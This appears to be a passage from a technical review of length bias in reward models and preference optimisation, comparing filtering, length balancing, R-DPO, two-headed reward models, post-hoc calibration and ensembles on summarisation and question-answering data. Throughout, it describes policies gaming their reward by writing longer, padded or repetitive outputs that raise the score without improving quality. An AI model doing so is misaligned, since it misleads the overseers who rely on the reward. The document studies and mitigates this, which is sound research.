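In another experiment on WebGPT, the panel seems to have valued extra length little. Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, much as Huang and colleagues did with reward whitening for summaries. The resulting policy averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of the time against the standard policy, which averaged 230. If the panel had favoured length at b = 1 and the answers had otherwise been equally good, the longer ones would have won 64% of the time. The reward model scored the shorter answers 0.30 lower on average, so it seems to have given too much reward for the extra 100 tokens.

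The same change worked less well on the other datasets, with win rates of 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD. The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, leaving long outputs out of training updates, and penalising length in the reward. Every policy that trained successfully still produced longer outputs than its starting model and had a lower reward than standard RLHF. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, which suggests that the policies had few ways to raise it other than producing longer outputs.

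### Balancing the preference data

Length balancing is the closest of these methods to a length filter, since both remove examples before training. A filter limits how far two lengths can differ, while balancing ensures the longer output is preferred half the time. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. If the preferred output was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would keep 200 of each.

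After balancing, knowing which output is longer doesn't help predict the label, although lengths can vary as much as before. Balancing can also remove less data than filtering. Judging by the overall imbalances, balancing had to remove at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, 19% of the Stack pairs and 26% of the RLCD pairs, while the summary filters on the Reddit posts removed 57%.

The table shows how balancing and two other changes to the training data affected the reward models. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred output higher. The correlation is between reward and length across eight outputs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

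| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |

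On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy was 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if longer answers still win more often in the held-out pairs, because a model that ignores length can't use it to predict the winner. But this model was less accurate than always choosing the longer answer, which gets 55.7%, so it had learned very little about quality. Singhal and colleagues didn't train a policy on it.

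Like the regression for Reddit summaries, balancing can remove real information about quality. If informative summaries usually beat terse ones on content, balancing would throw out many of those pairs but keep every pair in which the terse summary won, including those the labeller got wrong. Wins for terse summaries would then make up half of the data.

The RLCD result is harder to interpret. Balancing made the longer reply win exactly half the time, but the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is difficult to eliminate. The reward model may instead have learned to recognise helpful content, which takes more tokens to write, in which case its rewards should still rise with length. The balanced model's accuracy of 73.1% shows that it had learned something besides length. The policy trained on it averaged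 82 tokens, against 94 for the standard policy, and won 44% of comparisons between the two.

The best result was on Stack, where the policy trained on balanced data averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and the panel preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. The standard policy's answers averaged 257 tokens, so at b = 1 a preference for length alone would have given the shorter answers a win rate of only 37%. This is good evidence that the shorter answers had improved in some way other than length.

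They may have improved partly because they finished before the 256-token limit. If nearly all the standard policy's answers reached that limit, many must have stopped in the middle of a sentence or a piece of code, which a judge could reasonably dislike. But this can't be the only way to improve on the standard policy, because another Stack policy, trained with the mismatched answers described below, averaged 256 tokens and still beat it 58% of the time.

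### Why a small imbalance has a large effect

Always choosing the longer WebGPT answer gives the right label only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. To find out how such a weak pattern could have so much influence, Singhal and colleagues examined what reward models learned from each pair. They trained each model for five passes over the data and recorded how far it scored the preferred output above the rejected one. The average of this gap, excluding the first pass, is the model's confidence in the pair. It is high if the model learned the label firmly, near zero if it scored the two outputs about equally, and negative if it kept scoring the rejected output higher.

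For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, so the reward models had learned little from them. In the few pairs with high confidence, the preferred output was nearly always the longer one. In pairs with strongly negative confidence, the preferred output was mostly the shorter one, so the models had confidently but wrongly picked the longer one. The link between confidence and length was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length gain.

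Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models may rely too much on a small set of "easy" examples. A pair in which a long, detailed answer beats a short, poor one is easy to learn from. Many other pairs are harder because their answers differ in subtle ways or their labels are noisy. A reward model that learns mainly from the easy pairs will learn that longer is better and apply this rule to the rest.

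The model's confident errors are weaker evidence of length bias than they seem, because some of the pairs with negative confidence could be mislabelled. If a labeller chooses a short, bad answer by mistake, even a good reward model will score the longer one higher and be marked wrong.

A slight preference for longer answers can also produce a high correlation, because correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, not how steeply. If a reward model had learned nothing else, its scores would follow length almost perfectly. The WebGPT model's accuracy of 61.5% suggests that it had learned little else, which may partly explain its correlation of 0.72.

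Removing the easy pairs tests the researchers' explanation more directly. They kept roughly the half of the data on which the reward model had low confidence and trained a new one on it. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. If the easy pairs were the main source of the bias, removing them should have lowered the correlation more. A reward model apparently also learns to favour length, or features that go with it, from low-confidence pairs.

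Adding mismatched pairs to the reward model's training data worked better. In each pair, Singhal and colleagues made the preferred output a rejected answer to the question and the other a good answer to a different question. This trains the model to favour relevant answers. Although the method doesn't target length, it reduced the correlation on all three datasets, halving it on WebGPT, without lowering accuracy. A similar method for summaries could pair a mediocre summary of the landlord post, as the preferred output, with an excellent summary of a post about a wedding dress.

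Preference data can also favour shorter replies. The scores of a reward model trained to recognise harmless replies had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training a policy on it didn't make the replies longer. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't lengthen outputs by itself, and some newer reward models penalise length too. Still, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, from 2025, calls length bias a particularly prevalent form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

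A 13B reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7B one, so size doesn't seem to have been the main limitation. Training on the same preference pairs with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also increased average length, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

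## Summaries that grow longer during preference optimisation on TL;DR

DPO on the human comparisons from the TL;DR project also makes summaries longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the preferred summaries in these comparisons average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. The 2.7-token gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation in either group. Yet policies trained on these pairs wrote summaries about twice as long, on average, as those in the data.

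The researchers first trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model from 2023, to imitate TL;DR summaries, then applied DPO to 92,000 preference pairs with β at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05. They sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts from each policy and found that the summaries were longer when β was smaller. Summaries could run to 512 tokens, more than ten times the 48 that Stiennon and colleagues allowed. Smaller β also led to longer replies on a dialogue dataset, where preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7.

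### How a small preference grows

For any reward r, the policy that does best under a KL penalty of strength β is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities for each post add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the average of r − β log(π/π₀) as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. DPO aims for this policy too.

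Because the formula divides the reward by β, a smaller β amplifies even a weak preference for length and should give longer summaries. Suppose r includes 0.5 × ln(length), which is roughly what a 2.7-token gap implies if the two lengths in a pair are independent. Doubling a summary's length then adds 0.35 to its reward. At β = 0.5, this doubles the longer summary's probability relative to an otherwise equal shorter one. At β = 0.1 the factor is 32, and at β = 0.05 it is about 1,000. Average length grows much less than these factors suggest, because real policies don't reach them in one pass through the data and the starting model rarely writes very long summaries.

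In one post, a woman complained that her husband of 17 years won't go out on date nights. The starting model summarised it in 17 words. The DPO policy at β = 0.1 used 112 words. Its summary began "My boyfriend of two years", went through the complaint, then started again with "BF of two years" and repeated most of it. The researchers picked their examples to show their own method doing well, so this summary may be worse than usual, but it shows that extra length can come with repetition and basic errors.

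RLHF policies can also produce much longer summaries when the KL penalty is weak. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained one TL;DR policy with a KL penalty of 0.05 and another with none.

| KL penalty | Output length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 58% |
| 0 | 220 | 42% |

GPT-4 judged the summaries. The win rates sum to 100%, so they presumably come from comparing the two policies directly. At b = 1, length alone would have given the longer summaries an 81% chance of winning, but they lost more often than they won. Shen and colleagues take this as support for their view that length strongly affects the quality of concise summaries. But removing the KL penalty lets a policy deteriorate in many ways at once, so some of the losses may have had little to do with length.

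### A length penalty inside DPO

The correction in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, known as R-DPO, starts by subtracting α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the output and α is the penalty per token. The best policy is then the one above with r − α|y| in place of r:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

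r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

The penalty has changed sign because it moved to the other side of the equation. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the preferred output y_w and the rejected output y_l. Both belong to the same post, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the loss:

loss = −log σ(u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

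u = β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]

With α at zero, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The length term has a plus sign, as in the paper's formula, but still penalises length because it accounts for part of the preference label. If the preferred summary is longer, the term is positive and the loss is already lower, so the policy learns less from the pair. If the preferred summary is shorter, the policy learns more.

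The size of this effect depends on each pair's training weight, σ(−u − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)). At the start of training u is zero, so every pair in ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5. One example is the landlord post with α = 0.05, where the informative summary has about 35 tokens, the padded one 31 and the terse one 15.

| Preferred | Rejected | α × length difference | Initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
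| Informative | Terse | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Padded | Terse | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Terse | Informative | −1.0 | 0.73 |

The informative summary's win gets slightly less weight than the padded one's, although only the informative summary should have won. Like the regression for Reddit summaries, the term depends on length and doesn't measure coverage.

The correction can reverse a preference. If 62% of labellers choose the informative summary over the terse one, the log odds are 0.5. Training pushes u + 1.0 towards 0.5, so u should end up at −0.5, and the policy shifts towards the terse summary that most labellers rejected. With α at 0.02, u would end up near 0.1 and the policy would hardly shift.

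α therefore matters a lot, but the paper reports inconsistent values for TL;DR. Its length comparison uses 0.05, an appendix lists 0.02 and 0.05, and the main discussion of win rates gives 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.5, a ten-token difference would change the odds by a factor of about 150, so the smaller values are more plausible.

### What the correction did to length and win rates

With α = 0.05, the policy's summaries were only slightly longer than the starting model's. GPT-4 compared them with the preferred summaries in the dataset, and the correction lowered the win rate slightly on TL;DR and raised it slightly on dialogue. Neither change was statistically significant. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a 90% confidence interval of about ±5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

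Even so, the extra length of the standard summaries seems to have helped them little. The judge's instructions were to choose the summary that did better on "the most important points", with no mention of concision. A judge following these instructions should have preferred longer summaries that covered more, and a judge simply biased towards length would also have preferred longer ones.

The corrected policies with a low β matched the average length of the standard policy at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 15% higher on TL;DR and 20% higher on dialogue, and they had moved further from the starting model. This is good evidence that DPO had learned something useful besides length, since a policy could change more and win more often without writing more. It doesn't show that the correction itself improved quality, because the policies differed in β as well as α.

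The researchers tracked reply length during training on dialogue. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, standard DPO's replies were almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate had peaked. The corrected policy's replies barely lengthened at first. Its win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher than standard DPO's, with replies almost half as long. The researchers suggest that DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features, much as Singhal and colleagues suggested that reward models rely too much on easy pairs. The paper doesn't report the same test for TL;DR.

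More recent studies have tried the correction on other data, with mixed results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied it to repeated rounds of DPO, in which the policy's new outputs supply the next training pairs, and found that it reduced length only to a limited extent. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) write in *BA-DPO* that correcting length can also leave other biases in place or replace one bias with another.

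### A length preference that everyone shares

The α|y| term in R-DPO's loss can also be interpreted as a bias in the labels, rather than a penalty that the researchers impose, without changing the formula. Under this interpretation, labellers judge a summary by its quality plus α points per token, and the extra term accounts for their bias so that the policy doesn't have to learn it.

Ferrara and colleagues develop this second interpretation. Their method adds a bias term for each labeller to the DPO loss and estimates it during training. They call a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. On MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgements by 227 people, the method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

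They also prove a limit on what any such method can learn from labels. If enough labellers have judged the same pairs, the labels show how much more one labeller favours length than another, but not how much length bias they all share. In the landlord example, the predicted labels are the same whether the informative summary gains half a point from its extra content or from a shared bias towards longer text, so collecting more labels wouldn't distinguish the two.

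A policy trained to value the content would write more informative summaries than one trained to disregard the bias. By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues keeps the starting model's rate of long responses, but a researcher can set another target. They call this a normative decision that researchers can't derive from the labels. In R-DPO, the researcher makes a similar decision by choosing α.

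### Why the policy leaves the range of its data

The labellers' preference for length may not be the only reason that summaries got longer. For summaries of about 36 tokens, a b of 0.5 amounts to 0.014 points per token, and an α of 0.05 subtracts more than three times that. If DPO had only been learning the labellers' preference, the corrected policy should have written shorter summaries than the starting model, but its summaries were slightly longer. This argument is rough because the estimate of b is rough.

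The summaries may grow longer because of the optimisation method itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training process is sensitive to length. Its modified version of DPO produced outputs 10% to 40% shorter and also performed better.

Another possible explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on the two outputs in each pair. Suppose training halves the probability of a preferred summary and cuts the rejected one's to a twentieth. The preferred summary is now ten times as likely relative to the rejected one, so the loss falls even though both are less likely than before. The lost probability has to go to other summaries, possibly including 100-token ones that no labeller saw. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that, in a simplified setting, some of the policies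 with the lowest loss give nearly all their probability to outputs absent from the training data. In their analysis, β can slow this but not prevent it. The proof assumes that each output is either always preferred or always rejected and has its own adjustable probability, which is not true of a real language model. It also doesn't explain why the new outputs would be long.

The 2024 R-DPO study examined whether the longer summaries could be explained by the "implicit reward", β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. This reward had little or no relation to length on summaries from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policies' own outputs. The researchers concluded that DPO, like RLHF, exploits errors in its reward on outputs unlike the training data.

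This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A policy's own tokens are on average more likely under the policy than under the starting model, so each extra token tends to raise the total. If the average token added 0.01, a 60-token summary would score 0.6 and a 30-token one 0.3, even if the policy had no preference for length. The corrected policies showed the same correlation, although their outputs had hardly lengthened. This is consistent with the correlation coming partly from how the reward is defined.

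*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation, where further training against preferences makes outputs worse, in DPO and two related methods at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the newer tests of length corrections described here used other data, so it is uncertain how much a current model would lengthen its summaries on TL;DR.

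### Several reward models with the same bias

If a policy exploits the errors of one reward model, an obvious remedy is to use several. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on TL;DR with ensembles, each combining the scores of five reward models. They trained all the reward models on the same preference data. In some ensembles, the models differed only in the random seed for this training. In others, the researchers had also pretrained the underlying language models separately.

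The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so the scores need a common zero before anyone can combine them. To set one, the researchers added a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but often gave different summaries the highest score. When two of the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, each scored the same 64 summaries, their top choices matched 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% if they shared it. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time.

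Combining them helped. With the largest reward models, the best of 64 summaries beat the starting model's output at these rates:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it might have shared the ensembles' biases. But a separate language model not trained on those labels also ranked the ensembles above single reward models.

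The ensembles did not stop summaries from getting longer. After reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, TL;DR summaries had twice as many characters as at the start, and each ensemble member used alone produced a similar trend. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and much shorter than the policies' outputs.

The researchers' measure of copying, the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post, also doubled. They treat this as a second bias that the model exploited, because the preference data slightly favoured copying. But a summary twice as long has room for a longer shared sequence even if it copies at the same rate. The share of each summary copied from the post would have been a better measure.

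Averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. One can write the score from reward model m as

score_m = quality + shared error + own error_m

If the members' own errors are independent and equally large, averaging five members shrinks the typical size of those errors to about 45% of the original. Averaging doesn't reduce the error they share, however many members there are. Suppose each reward model scores the padded landlord summary 0.5 points too high because of its length. The mean, median and minimum of their scores are then all 0.5 too high. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores, to penalise summaries that the members disagreed about. That doesn't help here either, because an error common to all the members causes no disagreement.

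Pretraining the reward models in an ensemble separately doesn't change the preference labels, so every model can still learn the labellers' length preference. The researchers' own explanation is that reward models may extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, where ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty. Both explanations could be true, because the models could all learn a small preference for length between 24 and 48 tokens and then apply it to much longer summaries.

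A more diverse ensemble might do better. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that earlier work had stressed diverse reward signals. Fisch and colleagues train a policy for the worst case over a family of reward models intended to include at least one reasonable model. To address length bias, at least one model in the family would have to not reward padding. Training some of the models on length-balanced data might produce one, though Singhal and colleagues' balanced WebGPT model had learned little about quality.

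Whether a shared error makes summaries longer or shorter also depends on the reward. On a news dataset, Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for factual consistency with the article, and every policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict its source, but it is less useful.

### What a filter on training data can reach

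The 24-to-48-token filter limits how much length can affect most labels, but it does not limit the length of the policy's summaries once preference optimisation begins. Neither the DPO loss nor a reward model's score includes the 48-token limit. The training data also contain very few comparisons between a 40-token summary and a 100-token one, so they provide little evidence of whether labellers would have found the longer one tedious. The policy's behaviour at those lengths depends on how its training extrapolates from shorter summaries.

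Limiting output length works, as Stiennon and colleagues' 48-token limit showed. The limits were 128 tokens in Eisenstein and colleagues' work and 512 in the DPO study, which left room for summaries to double in length. A penalty such as α|y| applies at any length, but someone has to decide how large it should be. Labellers could also compare the trained policy's long summaries with shorter ones, which would replace extrapolation with evidence, although the labels could still contain a shared bias.

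Checking the filtered data wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the implicit reward hardly varied with length there. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls this kind of mismatch a "measurement-versus-optimization gap", in which researchers check a reward on one set of outputs but the policy produces another. To detect the problem, they would have to measure the length of the policy's summaries after training, whatever filter they used beforehand.

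## Subtracting length from a score, and what is lost with it

Researchers can correct the score instead of filtering the data. Any such correction needs an assumption about how much of the reward associated with length is bias. Researchers usually assume that all of it is, which works well for padding but badly for summaries that are long because they contain more information.

### A separate head for length

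A reward model's output layer, or head, computes the score from an internal representation of the text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave their reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length. Training adds the two scores, r_Q and r_L, and fits the sum to the preference labels:

loss = −log σ(r_Q(preferred) + r_L(preferred) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected))

This loss alone gives neither head a reason to specialise, so the researchers added a second term, in which ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples:

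length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Its lowest value is −1, reached when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head does not correlate with length at all. A third term pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal, so that they draw on different parts of the representation. After training, the researchers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

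Suppose the informative summary of the landlord post leads the terse one by 0.5 in the sum of the two scores, with 0.3 from the length head and 0.2 from the quality head. Dropping the length head reduces the lead to 0.2. That is right only if the 0.3 rewarded extra words rather than the dates and the offer, and we can't tell from the preference labels which it rewarded.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with a 7B model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People had preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs.

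| | Standard reward model | Quality head only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the preferred reply is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the preferred reply is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished, and accuracy fell by about one point. But judging from the last two rows, the quality head still scored the longer reply higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model.

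A head's scores can have no correlation with length across a batch and still be higher for the longer of two replies to the same prompt. This is because training computes the length loss from one correlation across the preferred replies in a batch and another across the rejected ones, without directly comparing the two replies in a pair. Some of the remaining preference for longer replies may be justified, since people also chose the longer reply in most pairs.

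Because a GPT-4 judge might favour length, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score from the judge against its average length. From 210 tokens upwards, the best policies trained on the quality head beat the best ones trained on the standard reward, even though the researchers had used more computing power to tune the standard policies, including with length penalties. Eight students who compared policies of similar average length also preferred those trained on the quality head. These comparisons are good evidence that the method improved something besides length.

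A fixed penalty per token also helped, but less. The researchers think this is because it can remove only a linear relation between reward and length.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. (This is not the team that replicated the Reddit project.) They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated score and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they take the average score of outputs of about the same length:

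calibrated margin = [score(A) − score(B)] − [average score near A's length − average score near B's length]

In the following invented example, a reward model has scored the three landlord summaries and thousands of others.

| Summary | Tokens | Score | Average score near that length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 15 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Padded | 31 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Informative | 35 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

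Before calibration, the padded summary scores 0.3 higher than the terse one, which gives it a predicted 57% chance of being preferred. After calibration, it scores 0.3 lower, and the chance falls to 43%. This is an improvement, because the two summaries contain the same facts. The informative summary's lead over the terse one falls from 0.9 to 0.2, which reduces its predicted chance of being preferred from 71% to 55%.

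Whether that second change is an improvement depends on the method's main assumption that outputs of any two lengths are equally good on average. The average score in the example is 0.7 higher near 35 tokens than near 15, and calibration treats the whole difference as bias. If 0.4 of that difference arose because longer summaries usually contain more of the important content, the informative summary should have kept a lead of 0.6, or 65%. Calibration uses only lengths and scores, so it can't detect this.

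The averages also depend on which outputs count as having about the same length. A narrow band around 35 tokens may contain too few summaries for a reliable average, but a wide one includes summaries with a different bias. If most summaries in a band of 33 to 37 tokens are 33 tokens long, their average is a better estimate for 33 tokens than for 35.

Huang and colleagues therefore use local regression. For each length, the method fits a straight line to the scores of outputs of similar length, giving more weight to the closest, and takes the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outputs whose scores are far from the line. Calibrating 300,000 outputs takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

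Calibration by local regression doesn't need a formula for how reward changes with length, unlike the log-ratio regression for Reddit summaries. But it also lacks that regression's quality term for each policy. In one test, Huang and colleagues pooled answers from 184 language models. If the stronger models also wrote longer answers, calibration would have subtracted some of their real advantage.

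In their tests, calibration nevertheless raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 labelled pairs, by an average of 3.11 points. The gains were larger for reward models with a stronger length bias. Policies trained with DPO on calibrated preferences also had higher length-controlled win rates, though this is weaker evidence because that measure makes a similar correction.

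#### Length across prompts and within a prompt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this calibration on a task where a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between reward and length, averaged over five reward models.

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all prompts pooled | 0.316 | 0.037 |
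| Answers to the same prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Calibration removed most of the correlation between length and score across prompts but, on average, none of it within a prompt. For four of the five models, the correlation within a prompt was negative after calibration, so longer answers tended to score lower. On school mathematics questions, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Fein and colleagues found that their own method did better than calibration, but the difference between the two correlations matters whichever method is best.

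A summary's length could easily predict its score because of differences between posts. Suppose long, eventful posts get long summaries with high scores, and short posts get short summaries with lower scores. Length then predicts the score across posts, even if longer summaries of any one post score no higher than shorter ones. Subtracting the average score at each length would penalise the longer summaries of a post for a difference between posts.

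### Pairs in which only length or content changes

Another way to correct the score is to train the reward model on pairs that separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create such pairs by editing existing responses in two ways:

- Content-fixed edits change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler, repeated sentences and redundant phrases.
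- Length-fixed edits keep the length but change the content, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information.

A classifier checks whether the meaning is preserved. The researchers sort responses by length into five groups, from very short to very long, and treat responses in the same group as equally long.

They first use the content-fixed edits to find preferences that depend on length. Suppose a reward model scores the padded landlord summary above this one:

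> Landlord is selling and wants me out in June. Can he?

The terse summary is an edit of the padded one that keeps its content but is about as long as the new summary. If the reward model scores the new summary above the terse one, its preference has flipped, which suggests that the padded summary had won because of its length. The researchers make several edits for each pair and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip.

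Kim and colleagues then add two kinds of training pair: one prefers the new summary to the terse one, and the other prefers the original response to an edit of the same length with worse content. They report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and led the policy to write more concise outputs that focused more on content.

The evidence for a revised label comes from the reward model itself, so if the model ranks two equally long summaries in the wrong order, the new pair reinforces that mistake.

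The method also needs a shorter version of each summary with the same content. The padded summary has one, but the informative summary can't be cut to 12 words without dropping the offer or a date, and a flip would then be a reasonable response to the missing fact. The classifier should reject such an edit, but then the summaries whose length is most useful have no comparison that holds content fixed. The method is therefore better at teaching a reward model to ignore padding than at teaching it how much extra length a fact justifies.

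### Leaderboards that control for length

Public leaderboards for chat assistants use the same idea. Dubois and colleagues calculate AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts and removing the term for length. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes between pairs of answers, introduced a similar correction called style control in 2024. It adjusts for formatting, such as headings and lists, as well as length. Researchers still use AlpacaEval's corrected rate, as Fein and colleagues did in their 2026 tests.

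Hu and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's win rates with human preferences. They prompted a late-2023 GPT-4 model in three ways and compared each set of answers with the model's ordinary ones.

| Prompt asks for | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

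The uncorrected rates were within about 5 points of people's preferences, while the corrected rates differed by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards isn't reliable. The gaps alone don't show this, because people may favour length too, and a correction that removed that bias would also move the rates away from people's preferences.

The correction's result in the last row is harder to defend. People liked these answers best, but the correction ranked them below the detailed answers and slightly below the ordinary ones. Unless people preferred them almost entirely for their length, the correction removed some real quality from their scores.

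Hu and colleagues instead propose controlling length before the comparison. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each answer with a reference from the same band. With length matched this way, people preferred the detailed answers 56.0% of the time and the answers to the third prompt 58.9% of the time, so roughly half of each lead remained. The judge's rates were within about one percentage point of people's.

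These bands are wide enough that answers of 20 and 190 words count as equally long, so a length preference can still affect the results. Summaries would need much narrower bands, and someone would have to write a good reference for each. Very short references might have to leave out facts that readers need.

### When extra words carry information

There is a good case against removing length from a score at all. Facts take words to state, so longer summaries may tend to be more useful. If they are, an accurate score should rise with length.

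Hu and colleagues' work supports this view. They divided preference into desirability and information mass, and measured information mass as conditional entropy, roughly the content in an answer that the instruction doesn't already determine. It rose with word count. They also tried to change desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Answers prompted to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic won much less than half of the time, while answers prompted to be logical or relevant won more than half.

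Entropy doesn't show which details are useful, though. The losing answers full of unrelated detail had about the same entropy as ordinary ones. For the landlord post, a sentence about the colour of the front door might add as much entropy as one giving the date the lease ends.

The researchers' interpretation isn't entirely consistent either. They had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and the average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09. They call this length bias, although in their framework the detailed answers should score higher because they contain more information.

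#### What reward models lose when they ignore length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured what a reward model loses when length is removed from it. They trained models on the WebGPT comparisons with length balancing, with the two heads from *ODIN*, and with a method of their own. A failure is a pair in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

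| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Failures when people chose the longer answer | Failures when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Two heads, length dropped | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive (Bu and colleagues) | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing corrections more than doubled the failures on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and argue that the corrections do not account for a legitimate wish for longer answers. But they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by what the question asked for, so two pairs of answers to the same question could end up in different groups. A longer answer could have won because it was correct, or because the labeller was biased towards length.

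Much of the increase in failures would also occur in any reward model that ignored length. A model that was right 62% of the time regardless of which answer was longer would fail on 38% of the pairs in both groups, which would account for about 19 points of the 25-point rise. The fall of 3 to 4 points in overall accuracy is better evidence that subtracting length loses something useful, though part of that fall may only reflect that the model can no longer use length as a shortcut.

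The adaptive method keeps the length head and adds a third head, which sets a weight w from the prompt alone:

score(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) × r_L(x, y)

The reward model can then give more weight to length for a question that needs a long explanation than for one that needs a single fact. On questions from several Reddit forums, including ones on baking and legal advice, its reliance on length followed the pattern in human ratings more closely than the standard or two-headed model's did. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the policy trained with it in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 28%, and rated the rest as ties. The new policy's answers were also shorter, averaging 228 tokens against 261.

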